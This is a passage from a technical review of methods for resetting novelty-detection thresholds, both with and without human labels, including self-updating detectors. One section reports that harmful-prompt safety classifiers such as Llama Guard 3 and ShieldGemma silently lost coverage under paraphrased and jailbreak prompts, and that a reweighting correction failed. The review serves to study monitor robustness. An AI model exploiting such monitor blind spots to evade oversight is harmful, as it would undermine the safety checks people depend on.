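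A fraud detector can train on new frauds for years without fraud becoming benign, but a gated learner's familiar population grows with every class it learns. The assumption of a stable benign class therefore does not carry over, and a conversion fitted only on the older classes can understate the false alarm rate. To avoid that, the engineer must hold back some examples of the new class and add them to the calibration set in the right proportion, which is a guess until the class has been arriving for a while.

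A novelty gate's detection rate also needs closer monitoring. In the worked example of a model that learns, resetting the threshold to 5% false alarms lowered detection from 64% to 44%. A fixed scale would make that adjustment automatically at every release, and customers would see no change in their settings. A security vendor can test each release on a library of past attacks, but a novelty gate's library shrinks because its examples stop being novel once the system learns them.

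## Resetting the threshold from unlabelled inputs, and the limit on doing so

Berlin's conversion requires inputs that someone has confirmed as benign. A deployed gate usually has plenty of recent inputs that nobody has checked, and setting the threshold from those would save a lot of work. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a way to do this and proves that any such method involves a trade-off.

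It is a July 2026 preprint by Vishnu Bindu Balachandran, an independent researcher. No one else appears to have reviewed or replicated it, and Balachandran intends to release the code only when a journal accepts the paper. The proofs that matter here are short enough to check by hand, but the measurements come from Balachandran alone. Most of the preprint concerns detectors that add their own decisions to their reference, but the part on calibration covers a fixed detector whose inputs change.

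### The threshold that needed resetting

Balachandran collected feature vectors from networks for images, text and scanned documents, and formed 96 combinations of a network, a familiar dataset and a novel one. The novelty score is the distance from an input's features to their nearest neighbours among stored training features. A threshold set on training data for a 10% false alarm rate produced a rate of 19.4%. The rate was between 1.3 and 2.2 times the target, depending on the type of network.

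The cause was a change in the spread of the features. Balachandran had rescaled them so that every dimension varied equally across the training data, but on familiar test inputs the dimensions varied by different amounts. Re-centring the scores closed none of the gap. Correcting both mean and variance, using the true values for the test data, closed about 75% of it, which would leave false alarms at about 12%. The same correction closed only 38% when the values were estimated from the stream.

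The preprint calls this drift, although nothing changed over time. The rescaling came from the training data, so the problem resembles calibrating on inputs the model has trained on. Calibrating on held-out familiar data fixes it. Resetting the threshold without labels is useful when no such data exists or when it no longer resembles the traffic.

### Choosing what share of the stream to flag

Balachandran's procedure, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), never tries to work out which inputs are novel. It puts the threshold at a quantile of the recent scores, which amounts to choosing what share of the stream to flag. If a share π of the stream is novel, then

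share flagged = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × detection rate

The detection rate can't be negative, so the false alarm rate is at most the share of inputs flagged divided by (1 − π). Setting the threshold at the 1 − α(1 − π) quantile flags a share α(1 − π), which keeps the false alarm rate at or below α whatever the novel inputs' scores are. With a 10% target and 5% novel inputs, the gate flags 9.5% of the stream. Even if every flagged input were familiar, the false alarm rate would be 9.5 out of 95, or 10%.

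The engineer doesn't know π, so CDC estimates it:

1. It scores the latest n inputs and computes each one's conformal p-value against the old calibration set.
2. It counts the p-values above ½, divides the count by n/2 and subtracts the result from 1. This is the Storey estimate of the novel share.
3. It adds a margin for sampling error, 2√(ln(2/η)/2n), where η sets the accepted chance of failure. The result is π̂.
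4. It sets the threshold at the quantile 1 − α(1 − π̂) of the n scores, raised by a further margin of √(ln(2/η)/2n) + 1/n.
5. It applies that threshold to the next batch, then repeats the process with newer inputs.

Step 2 works because familiar inputs that match the calibration set have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them are above ½. Novel inputs mostly have small p-values, so doubling the count above ½ gives roughly the number of familiar inputs. In a window of 4,000 inputs, 200 of them novel, about 1,900 of the 3,800 familiar ones have p-values above ½, and the estimated novel share is 1 − 1,900/2,000, or 5%.

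If familiar inputs now score higher than the calibration set did, their p-values shrink and fewer land above ½. CDC counts the missing ones as novel inputs, so it overestimates π and flags fewer inputs, which is the safe direction of error for false alarms. The table continues the example with η = 5% and only 46% of familiar p-values above ½ after drift.

| Window of 4,000 inputs, 200 novel | Estimated novel share | Inputs flagged |
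|---|---|---|
| No drift, no margins | 5.0% | 380 |
| Drift, no margins | 12.6% | 350 |
| Drift, with margins | 16.9% | 246 |

The estimate can also be too low, because some novel inputs may look familiar enough to have p-values above ½. If 40 of the 200 do, the estimate remains safe on average only if drift has pulled at least 40 familiar inputs below ½. Checking this requires labels. Balachandran proposes replacing the estimate with the largest novel share the operator is prepared to design for, which avoids any assumption about what the novel inputs look like.

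Underestimating the share of novel inputs does little damage when they are rare. If CDC estimated the share at zero when it was really 5%, the false-alarm rate could reach 10/95, or 10.5%. Using current scores instead of old ones provides most of the protection.

The guarantee also requires the inputs in the window to be independent draws from one mixture. Novel inputs often arrive in bursts, and Balachandran derives a wider margin for that case. With 4,000 inputs and bursts of 100, the margin is about 40 percentage points, far more than the 10% budget, so the gate would flag nothing. The experiments use the ordinary margin instead.

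### What CDC achieved

The main results come from 1,695 runs in which the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms and at most 10% of the stream was novel. CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. It averaged 4.1% on the runs with bursts and 4.3% on a repeat with new random seeds.

Balachandran found that CDC's median detection rate was 67% of the rate achieved with a threshold set on labelled familiar test data, and 63% in the repeat. This percentage ranged from 59% for text to 78% for general-purpose image networks.

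The resulting threshold is safe but not well calibrated, since an engineer who asks for 10% false alarms gets about 4%. The margins explain a little of the difference. A version without the margin in step 3 had 4.5% false alarms and 71% of the benchmark detection rate. Novel inputs also take up some of the flags. If 5% of the stream is novel and the gate catches all of it, only 4.5 of the 9.5 percentage points are left for familiar inputs, whose false alarm rate is then 4.7%.

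The same arithmetic limits how many novel inputs CDC can catch. It flags at most a share α(1 − π) of the stream, so it can catch at most α(1 − π)/π of the novel inputs. With a 10% target, that limit is 90% when a tenth of the stream is novel, 40% when a fifth is, and 10% when half is. A gate that feeds a learner would therefore miss most of a new class that arrived in large numbers, which is when there is most to learn. Balachandran's simulations included streams that were half novel, but the main calibration results exclude them.

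Strict targets also need large windows. With 4,000 inputs and η = 5%, the margin in step 4 is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gate with a 1% target would flag nothing. It would need a window of more than 18,000 inputs to flag anything.

Balachandran computed all the features once and stored them, so the experiments don't show how CDC behaves when the model retrains. After an update, the window would have to be rescored with the new model. Any inputs in the window that the model has since trained on would make the threshold too low. Dropping them would also make it too low, because the gate selected them for their high scores. It is safest to wait for a full window of inputs that arrive after the update. CDC does avoid one source of bias by calibrating on every recent input, not only on those the gate passed as familiar.

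### Two explanations for the same scores

Balachandran's two-world theorem explains why a label-free method can't simply recover the lost detection. Take a gate whose old threshold flagged exactly 10% of familiar inputs. It now receives 10,000 inputs, and 1,450 of them score above that threshold. There are at least two possible explanations:

- In the drift case, all 10,000 inputs are familiar, but unusual familiar inputs have become more common.
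- In the novelty case, 9,500 inputs are familiar and behave as before, so 950 of them score above the old threshold. The other 500 are novel, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of the top tenth of familiar inputs.

The scores and the Storey estimate (5%) are the same in both cases, so any procedure that doesn't use labels will choose its threshold the same way in both.

To keep false alarms at 10% in the drift case, the gate can flag only 1,000 of the 1,450 high scorers. In the novelty case, the novel inputs are spread among those 1,450 in the same way as the familiar ones, so the gate catches the same fraction of them, 1,000/1,450, or 69%. For a target α and a novel share π, the high scorers make up π + α(1 − π) of the stream and the gate may flag only α, so the highest detection rate it can guarantee is

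α / (π + α(1 − π))

For α = 0.10 and π = 0.05, this is 0.10/0.145 ≈ 0.69. Someone with labels could keep the old threshold in the novelty case and catch all 500 novel inputs.

The ceiling drops quickly as novel inputs become more common, and it is much lower for a strict false alarm target.

| Novel share | Ceiling, 10% target | CDC's median share of benchmark detection, 10% target | Ceiling, 1% target |
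|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 75% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 54% | 9% |

Balachandran points out that CDC's overall median of 67% is close to the 69% ceiling for a 5% novel share, but, as the preprint acknowledges, this doesn't show that CDC was nearly as good as possible on these data. The ceiling applies to novel inputs that perfectly imitate rare familiar ones, and the novel inputs in the test datasets didn't. CDC's medians at 5% and 10% are above the ceiling.

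The example also shows what different rules would do with the same 10,000 scores. CDC appears here without its margins.

| Rule | Share flagged | False alarms, drift case | False alarms, novelty case | Detection, novelty case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 66% |
| Flag the top 10% of the stream | 10% | 10% | 6.9% | 69% |
| Discard the top 5% as novel, then set the threshold for 10% of the rest | 14.5% | 14.5% | 10% | 100% |

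Flagging the top 10% reaches the ceiling exactly, as Balachandran notes. The discarding rule is exactly right in the novelty case because it assumes that case is the true one. Any method that exceeds the ceiling must rule out one of the two cases, by assumption or with labels.

### Assuming that nothing novel has arrived

In *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) exclude novel inputs from their setting. They study image classifiers that output a set of possible classes, calibrated so that the set contains the correct class 90% of the time. When two standard methods were calibrated on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same objects, that rate fell to 64% for one and 38% for the other.

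Their correction compares the classifier's confidence on old and new images. If 10% of the new images have a confidence below 0.3 but only 4% of the old ones do, it recalibrates on the old labelled images for 96% coverage, expecting to get about 90% on the new ones. It makes a second estimate from the high-confidence end and uses whichever coverage target is higher. This closed most of the gap on several changed versions of ImageNet, and nearly all of it on some.

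Yilmaz and Heckel say that calibrating from unlabelled data is impossible in general, and they prove that their method works only for a simple artificial shift. Novel inputs would make the method correct for a shift that hadn't happened. For example, if 5% of the new images showed unknown objects and had very low confidence, they would fill half of the bottom tenth of confidence scores.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested another correction on four classifiers that judge whether prompts to a language model are harmful. When a monitor detects a change in the scores, the system trains a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones. It then gives more weight to the calibration prompts that look most like the new ones and recomputes the threshold. This method, weighted conformal prediction, remains valid when the inputs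 change if the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and the weights are accurate.

The target was again 90% coverage. The table shows what happened when the new prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests.

| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, old threshold | After, reweighted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
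| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The correction worked for DeBERTa but failed for the other three classifiers without any error message. Each classifier represents a prompt as 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the regression could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every calibration prompt as nothing like the new ones and gave them all the minimum weight, which left the calibration essentially unchanged because the weights were equal.

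Compressing the descriptions to 32 numbers fixed this for the two larger models on a different test, in which the new prompts were jailbreaks from public collections. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers ShieldGemma failed again, and with 128 both models failed. Leong didn't check the fix on the other kinds of change.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, which the method assumes doesn't happen. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained by answering "harmless or harmful", and a classifier that always did so would have perfect coverage but be useless.

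Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed sample. Its false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one, and recalibrating it on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. That recalibration relied on knowing that the sources were harmless. Leong also first dropped every prompt that DeBERTa scored as probably harmful, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so DeBERTa's scores helped determine which data were used to calibrate its monitor.

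### Assuming that novel inputs stand apart

The discarding rule in the table assumes that the highest-scoring inputs are the novel ones. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, concludes that this kind of cleaning conditions the calibration set without purifying it. Discarding helps if the rule removes far more contaminated points than clean ones and if the clean points it removes have ordinary scores. A novelty gate that discards by its own novelty score doesn't meet the second condition, because the familiar inputs it removes have the high scores that determine where the threshold should be.

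Leaving contamination in the calibration data is often the milder error. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that it usually makes the detector too cautious, so the detector misses more outliers but doesn't raise more false alarms.

With a strict false alarm target, however, detection can fall sharply. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) tested label-free thresholds on a detector of fake speech recordings with a 1% false alarm target. When the stream used to set the threshold contained no fakes, a threshold at the 99th percentile matched one set with labels and detected 70.7% of fakes. When fakes made up 5% of that stream, detection fell to 17.2%. A fall of this size is unavoidable, because the gate flags only 1% of the stream and so can catch at most a fifth of the fakes. CDC would face a slightly lower limit of 19%.

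The same experiment included a rule based on the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme scores barely affect. The rule kept false alarms near 1% until fakes exceeded about 10% of the stream. It uses the middle of the scores to estimate where the top of the familiar scores should be, so it assumes that the tail hasn't changed independently of the middle. In the drift case above, it would raise nearly as many false alarms as the old threshold.

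On a 2021 set of recordings, where the familiar speech had changed too, the frozen threshold gave a 20.2% false-alarm rate. Resetting it restored the 1% false-alarm rate but not the detection rate, because genuine and fake recordings overlapped among the highest scores.

*CyberCane* (2026) reports a similar test on phishing emails, also with a 1% target. It fits two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled mail and sets the threshold from the lower one, which it treats as legitimate mail. For the trained detectors calibrated on two older email collections, this reduced false alarms, but only to between 5% and 10%. The CyberCane detector stayed within 0.3% and caught 62% of the phishing, though it didn't keep this advantage on older mail.

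Giving each method the true share of phishing didn't help. Every detector, including CyberCane, had a false alarm rate between 5.5% and 8.5%. Even when 5% of a stream is known to be novel, flagging the highest-scoring 5% misses phishing that looks ordinary and catches legitimate mail that looks odd.

### Assuming that each class keeps its own distribution

In *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) assume that the known classes may become more or less common and a new class may appear, but the inputs within each known class keep the same distribution. This rules out the drift case above, unless the unusual familiar inputs form a class of their own. Garg and colleagues show that the problem is well posed under this assumption, and they estimate the novel share with a classifier and unlabelled data.

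A further assumption about the novel class is still necessary, because without one neither the class proportions nor the novel class's distribution is identifiable (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*). If 5% of the inputs in a stream look strange, 5% might be novel, or 10% might be, with half of those looking just like a known class. Many methods assume that the novel class is separable from the others. Liu and colleagues allow overlap, but they require the ratio between the class distributions to follow a particular mathematical form.

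If the inputs within the familiar classes change as well, the conditions that earlier work found sufficient are no longer enough to identify the novel class, according to *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025). A gated learner can easily face this problem, since it meets new classes while its old ones keep changing. An engineer who can't justify any of these assumptions has to get some of the inputs labelled.

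## Resetting the threshold with human labels

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proved that an unlabelled stream isn't always enough to tell whether high scores come from novel inputs or from unusual familiar ones. A person who looks at the inputs can usually tell. Many gates already send the inputs they flag to a person, so the engineer gets those labels without extra labelling work. But the labels cover only one side of the threshold, because nobody looks at the inputs the gate passed, which include the misses.

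Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, have people check a random sample of the passed inputs as well. Their "false positive" is a novel input accepted as familiar, which this report calls a miss. Their example is medical scans, where labelling an unknown disease as a known one does more harm than sending an ordinary scan to a doctor. Their system therefore keeps the miss rate below a target α, usually 5%, and lets the false alarm rate vary, whereas a conformal threshold limits the false alarm rate and lets the miss rate vary.

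Their scores are also higher for familiar inputs, the reverse of most scores in earlier sections. The gate therefore flags any input that scores at or below the threshold, and raising the threshold makes the gate stricter.

### From labels to the next threshold

The system works as follows:

1. The threshold starts at the highest possible score, so a person labels every input.
2. Once the threshold has come down, a person labels every input that scores at or below it, and labels each input above it with probability p. The experiments use p = 0.2.
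3. For each candidate threshold λ on a grid, the system estimates the miss rate from the novel inputs that people have found so far.
4. It adds a margin ψ for sampling error and adopts the lowest λ for which the estimate plus ψ is at most α. The lowest is best because it sends the fewest familiar inputs to people.

Step 3 has to correct for the fact that people see all the flagged inputs but only a fifth of the passed ones. It does so with importance weights. A novel input that the gate flagged counts once, and a novel input from the random sample counts 1/p times, or five times here, because it stands for four others that nobody checked. The estimate is then

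miss rate at λ = (total weight of labelled novel inputs scoring above λ) / (total weight of all labelled novel inputs)

This version comes from ASAT, a follow-up system. The 2024 proof divides by the number of novel inputs that have arrived, which the system can't compute because some passed unchecked.

Suppose 1,000 novel inputs arrived while the threshold was 2. The gate flagged 950 and passed 50, and random checks found 10 of those 50. Without weights, the estimated miss rate is 10/960, or about 1%. Weighting each of the 10 misses by 5 gives the correct rate of 50/1,000, or 5%.

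The margin used in the experiments is

ψ = 0.5 × √( (c/N) × [ln ln(0.75cN) + ln(1/δ)] )

where N is the number of novel inputs behind the estimate and δ, set to 0.2, is the nominal chance of failure. The factor c equals 1 − β + β/p², where β is the share of those inputs found by random checks. It widens the margin when the estimate leans on a few heavily weighted labels. In the example, β is 1%, c is 1.24 and ψ is 3.3 percentage points.

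| Candidate threshold | Sampled novel inputs above it | Estimated miss rate | Estimate plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 4.8% |

With a 5% target and only these three candidates, the next threshold is 3.

### A margin that holds at every step

An ordinary confidence interval covers one estimate made at one time. This system makes a new estimate after every label and then picks the lowest threshold that looks safe, which favours thresholds whose misses it happens to have undercounted. Over thousands of steps, an ordinary 95% interval would almost certainly fail at some point. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain their true values, however long the series runs. The ln ln term provides the extra width this requires, and it grows slowly, from about 1.9 at a thousand novel inputs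 to 2.6 at a million.

The labels aren't independent either, because earlier thresholds decided which inputs people saw. Vishwakarma and colleagues show that the estimation errors nevertheless form a martingale, meaning the next error has an expected value of zero whatever came before. They apply a known bound for martingales and widen it to cover every candidate threshold. If the stream doesn't change, the miss rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ once enough novel inputs have arrived for the bound to apply.

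The bound they prove is much wider than the formula above. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the same δ, it would need roughly 17,000 labelled novel inputs to permit any threshold under a 5% target. The experiments use the formula's narrower margin, with constants tuned on simulated coin tosses so that the interval failed less than 5% of the time. As described, the simulation counted failures at each step separately, which is a weaker test than checking whether the interval ever failed.

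### Misses hold steady while false alarms rise

The main simulation draws 100,000 scores, 20% of them novel. Familiar scores have a mean of 5.5 and novel scores a mean of −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. Over ten runs, the system kept misses under 5% and its threshold moved towards the best one. Without the margin, misses exceeded 5%. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 photographs with six existing novelty scores. There, a fixed threshold set for 5% false alarms missed far more than 5% of novel images.

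In another simulation, the familiar inputs change at step 50,000 and their mean score falls from 5.5 to 5, while the mean novel score remains −5. The miss rate stays under control, but the gate accepts fewer familiar inputs.

Both results follow from estimating the threshold on novel inputs only, so changes in the familiar ones can't affect it. The threshold that misses 5% of novel inputs is 1.58 before and after the shift. It flags 16.4% of familiar inputs before the shift and 19.6% after, because more of them now score below 1.58. If 20% of inputs are novel, people would label about 46 of every 100 inputs before the shift and 48 after it, because the extra false alarms go to them.

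That is a lot of labelling even when nothing changes. It suits a clinic where a doctor would have read most of the scans anyway, but not a system that processes millions of inputs a day.

### Retraining the scorer as well

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2026) comes closer to a learning system by retraining the scorer on the novel inputs that people find, then setting a new threshold. The scorer is a small network on top of fixed image features. In the main experiments, the method retrains it after every 100 new novel images at first, and less often later.

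Replacing a scorer, even with a better one, requires a new threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six candidate models for a gate that decides when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that gave 2% false alarms varied by more than a factor of three across the models, and in the worst case, using one model's threshold for another lowered F1 by 28 points.

The importance weights remain valid when the scorer changes, because they depend on how each input came to be labelled, not on its score. The system can therefore rescore its old labelled inputs with the new network. But the network has trained on those inputs, so the estimated miss rate will probably be too low and the threshold will let too many novel inputs through.

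Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee for a "calibration-safe" variant, which estimates a new scorer's miss rate only from inputs that arrive after training. The old scorer and its threshold stay in use until the new scorer has enough labels. Their experiments reuse all the labels and switch to each new scorer immediately, so they don't test this variant.

Reuse did no visible harm in those experiments. On CIFAR-10, misses stayed under 5%, and when ASAT started from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more familiar images than a system that adapted only the threshold. The scorer is small and its features are fixed, which may limit how much it can memorise. A further set of tests, which varied the settings one at a time, is weaker evidence about reuse because the scorer there only multiplies a single number by one constant and adds another, so it can't overfit meaningfully.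 Retraining a whole network is likely to produce a larger bias, like the one Fontanel and colleagues found when they set thresholds on training images.

The safe variant adds a delay. In the one-number tests, ASAT needed about 2,500 inputs, or roughly 500 novel ones, before it could set its first threshold for a 5% target. If the scorer retrained after every 100 novel inputs and each version needed 500 fresh ones, the version in use would always be about five versions behind the latest.

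### When learning removes inputs from the novel group

ASAT learns to recognise novel inputs as novel, and both guarantees assume that the distribution of novel inputs stays the same. A gated learner breaks this assumption because it trains on novel inputs until they are familiar.

Suppose half of the novel inputs belong to a class that the gate misses 1% of the time and half to a class that it misses 9% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5%. If the system learns the first class, the miss rate on the remaining novel inputs rises to 9%, even if no scores change.

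The stored labels also go out of date, as the outlier sets for image classifiers did. Once the model learns a class, the engineer has to remove that class's inputs from the record, which is possible only if the labelers recorded the class and not just "novel".

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, describe a system for medical images that would allow the threshold to be reset with human labels. Doctors give a diagnosis, and the system labels it familiar or novel using a list of the classes the model is meant to handle. If the list grows, the system can relabel the old diagnoses.

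CHILD uses human labels to improve the novelty score, but it doesn't bound the miss rate. Doctors review up to 5% of the images, chosen from those just on the familiar side of an estimated boundary. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the average miss rate on four benchmarks fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. Images outside the chosen band have no chance of review, so no weighting can turn these labels into an estimate of the overall miss rate. Estimating that rate requires using part of the labelling budget for random checks.

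Yamada and colleagues tested a sudden change in the novel images, though not one caused by learning. When the novel images switched from digits, house numbers and textures to photographs resembling the familiar ones, the miss rate temporarily rose above 5%. The reverse switch did not push it above 5%. When the novel images changed from scenes to CIFAR-100 objects, ASAT at first missed more of them than the system with a fixed scorer, because it had specialised in the earlier novel images. A model that learns the most distinctive classes first may often face the harmful switch, because the classes it has yet to learn would resemble those it knows.

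### Detecting a change and starting again

One of two remedies that Vishwakarma and colleagues propose for a changing stream is to estimate the miss rate from only the most recent novel inputs. In the simulations, a window of 5,000 novel inputs allowed changes to be detected early but left too wide a margin to reach the best threshold, and a window of 10,000 was a better compromise. If 20% of inputs are novel, 10,000 novel inputs take 50,000 steps to arrive, so labels from a class that the model has since learned would stay in the window for a long time.

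The other remedy is to restart when the miss rate has clearly risen, meaning that the estimate at the previous threshold, minus the margin, exceeds α. The system then empties the window and returns the threshold to the maximum, so people label everything again. In the simulations, misses dropped to zero immediately and the gate recovered gradually.

As printed, the test would almost never detect a change. The system chose the previous threshold only one step earlier, so that the estimate plus the margin was at most α. To trigger the test, the next label would have to raise the estimate by twice the margin, and a single label can't do that once there are more than a handful of labels. The test did detect changes in the simulations, so the code presumably works differently. An engineer could instead test a threshold that has stayed fixed for some time.

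A restart costs as many labels as the first start. The table gives the averages from the simulations with a 5% target.

| Novel share | Inputs labelled before the first threshold | Novel inputs among them | Inputs until the miss rate is within 1 point of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |

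The system always needs about 354 novel inputs, so the number of labels depends on how rare novel inputs are. They become rarer with each class the learner learns. At a novel share of 1%, a restart would take about 35,000 labels. Stricter targets also require more inputs. In the ASAT tests, a 1% miss target at a novel share of 20% took 66,000 inputs, compared with 2,500 for a 5% target.

A gated learner's update times are known, so labeling could restart after every update without waiting for a test to trigger it. But if the novel share is 5% and the model updates every 5,000 inputs, people would never stop labeling every input. It takes less labeling to drop only the labels for the class just learned, rescore the rest with the new model and recompute the threshold at once. This works if the model hasn't trained on the remaining inputs and the other novel classes still arrive in the same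 proportions.

Statisticians have better-founded tests for change than the one above. In *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) start a new confidence sequence with every observation and declare a change when no single value fits inside all of them. If each sequence has a 0.1% chance of ever excluding the true value, false alarms about a change come at least 1,000 observations apart on average. Their bound on the delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the size of the change, so detecting a rise in the miss rate half as large could take about four times as many labels.

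Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor all candidate thresholds at once by placing an imaginary bet that each one's miss rate exceeds the target. For a 5% target, the stake could start at 1 and be multiplied by 1.95 after each miss and by 0.95 after each novel input caught. If the true miss rate is at most 5%, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 9%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 220 novel inputs, provided that people label all of them. The method drops any threshold whose stake reaches 20, and if none are left, the model needs updating.

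Timans and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers each threshold over time, but not a strategy that switches among the surviving ones. They also assume that the true label arrives after every decision. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the need for true labels by combining a few of them with many generated by a model, which gives tighter bounds than the true labels alone.

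### When the labels are wrong

Both human-label systems assume that the labels are always correct. Yamada and colleagues leave labeling errors to future work and suggest borrowing corrections from research on training with noisy labels. Some errors matter far more than others because of the weights.

Suppose 20% of inputs are novel, and the gate misses 5% of the novel ones and flags 10% of the familiar ones. If reviewers get 1% of labels wrong at random, the estimated miss rate is 8.3%. Most of the excess comes from familiar inputs that the gate passed and a reviewer labeled novel. If only 2% of inputs are novel, the same labeling error rate gives an estimate of 33%, and the gate would have to flag about 85% of familiar inputs to bring the estimate down to 5%. It would then miss few novel inputs but flag so many familiar ones that it would be nearly useless. The problem grows as the learner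 makes novel inputs rarer.

Having a second person check the passed inputs that were labeled novel would fix most of this with little extra labeling. In the 2% example, people label about 2,900 of the 10,000 inputs, but only about 20 of those are passed inputs labeled novel, and those 20 cause nearly all of the problem.

Labeling a novel input as familiar is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, because it makes the threshold look safer than it is. A novel input that scores as familiar may look familiar to a person too. If reviewers wrongly accept half of the novel inputs that the gate passed, an estimated miss rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 9.5%. More labels from the same reviewers will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. To check for this bias, the engineer needs inputs whose status is known independently of the reviewers, such as scans with a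 later biopsy result.

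## Detectors that add their own decisions to their reference

Labeling by people takes time, and a gate that needs thousands of labels after every model update may never catch up. Many detectors instead treat their own decisions as labels and add the inputs they have judged to the reference against which they score later inputs. This gives them new examples without human labeling, including examples of new classes that no earlier calibration set contains. The risk is self-poisoning, where wrong decisions enter the reference and make further wrong decisions more likely.

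### Recruiting the most confident images first

Rios, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *incDFM*, built a detector that adds one class at a time to what counts as familiar. Each unlabelled batch mixes fresh images of old classes with images of one class the detector has never met. A pre-trained network, whose weights never change, turns each image into features. For each old class the detector stores a subspace, the few directions in which that class's features vary most. The novelty score is the error left after reconstructing an image's features from the old subspace that fits it best. The detector handles each batch in five steps:

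1. It scores every image and recruits the top R per cent as novel.
2. It fits a provisional subspace for the new class to those recruits.
3. It divides each remaining image's error under the old classes by its error under the provisional subspace, and recruits the top R per cent by this ratio.
4. It refits the provisional subspace to all recruits so far and returns to step 3. It stops at a maximum number of rounds, or when a small set of held-back familiar images suggests that no novel ones remain.
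5. It stores the final subspace, and the class counts as familiar from the next batch on.

The ratio in step 3 helps separate images that a single score can't. Suppose an image of the new class and an odd image of an old class both have an error of 8 under the old subspaces. If the provisional subspace gives them errors of 4 and 8, their ratios are 2 and 1, and the detector recruits the new-class image first.

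Rios and colleagues also measured how much worse a detector performs when it learns from its own decisions. They ran each detector twice, updating it once with the images it had flagged and once with the truly novel images. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The single-threshold version uses the same subspaces as incDFM but picks all the images to add at once.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, own decisions | CIFAR-10, true novel images | CIFAR-100, own decisions | CIFAR-100, true novel images |
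|---|---|---|---|---|
| incDFM | 98.2 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Single threshold | 74.0 | 83.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.2 | 75.8 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| ODIN | 81.6 | 87.3 | 56.0 | 69.5 |
| Softmax | 66.6 | 73.8 | 45.7 | 67.2 |

incDFM lost almost nothing by learning from its own decisions, while the softmax detector lost 21.5 points on CIFAR-100. Recruiting in rounds seems to be the main reason incDFM held up, because the single-threshold version also has the frozen network and separate subspaces that protect old classes, yet it lost 9 points on CIFAR-10.

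The test conditions suited incDFM because every batch contained a new class that made up at least a fifth of the images. Its area under the precision–recall curve fell only from 98.2% to 95.0% as the mix went from one new image per old image to one per four, but even a fifth is a high share of new images for a deployed gate. The printed algorithm also recruits images in its first round before any stopping check, so a batch with nothing new in it would still produce a "new class" made of odd old images. The algorithm never removes recruited images, so an early mistake affects every later round for that batch.

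### Relabelling everything at each step

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a detector that knows only familiar images and makes no assumption about what novel ones look like. It scores an image by its average distance to the nearest training images, adjusted for how the features vary. During deployment, a second detector of the same kind models the images flagged so far, and the score becomes

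score = distance to familiar images − λ × distance to flagged images

An image that resembles earlier flagged images looks more novel. The weight λ limits the influence of a small number of flagged images. To set λ, the method resamples each set of images many times and measures how much the set's estimated spread varies. λ is small when few images have been flagged, because the estimate is then unstable, and zero when none have been.

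As flagged images accumulate, the method shifts weight to a neural network trained to separate the two groups. The printed formula multiplies the number of flagged images by a setting of 100 and caps the result at 1, so a single flagged image would shift all the weight to the network. The code presumably divides by 100 instead.

At each step the current model relabels all the images seen since deployment and resets its threshold so that 95% of the original training images count as familiar. Those training images are the main safeguard, because they are known to be familiar and stay in the reference permanently. Relabelling also means the method can correct earlier mistakes, which incDFM can't do. However, the model doing the relabelling was trained on the old labels, so it will tend to repeat them.

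In the main experiment, at each of five steps, 100 images arrived, ten of them novel. The table gives the average over the steps and over five sets of novel images.

| Familiar images | AUROC, never updated | AUROC, updated | Miss rate at 5% false alarms, never updated | Miss rate at 5% false alarms, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 90.1% | 63.9% | 36.9% |
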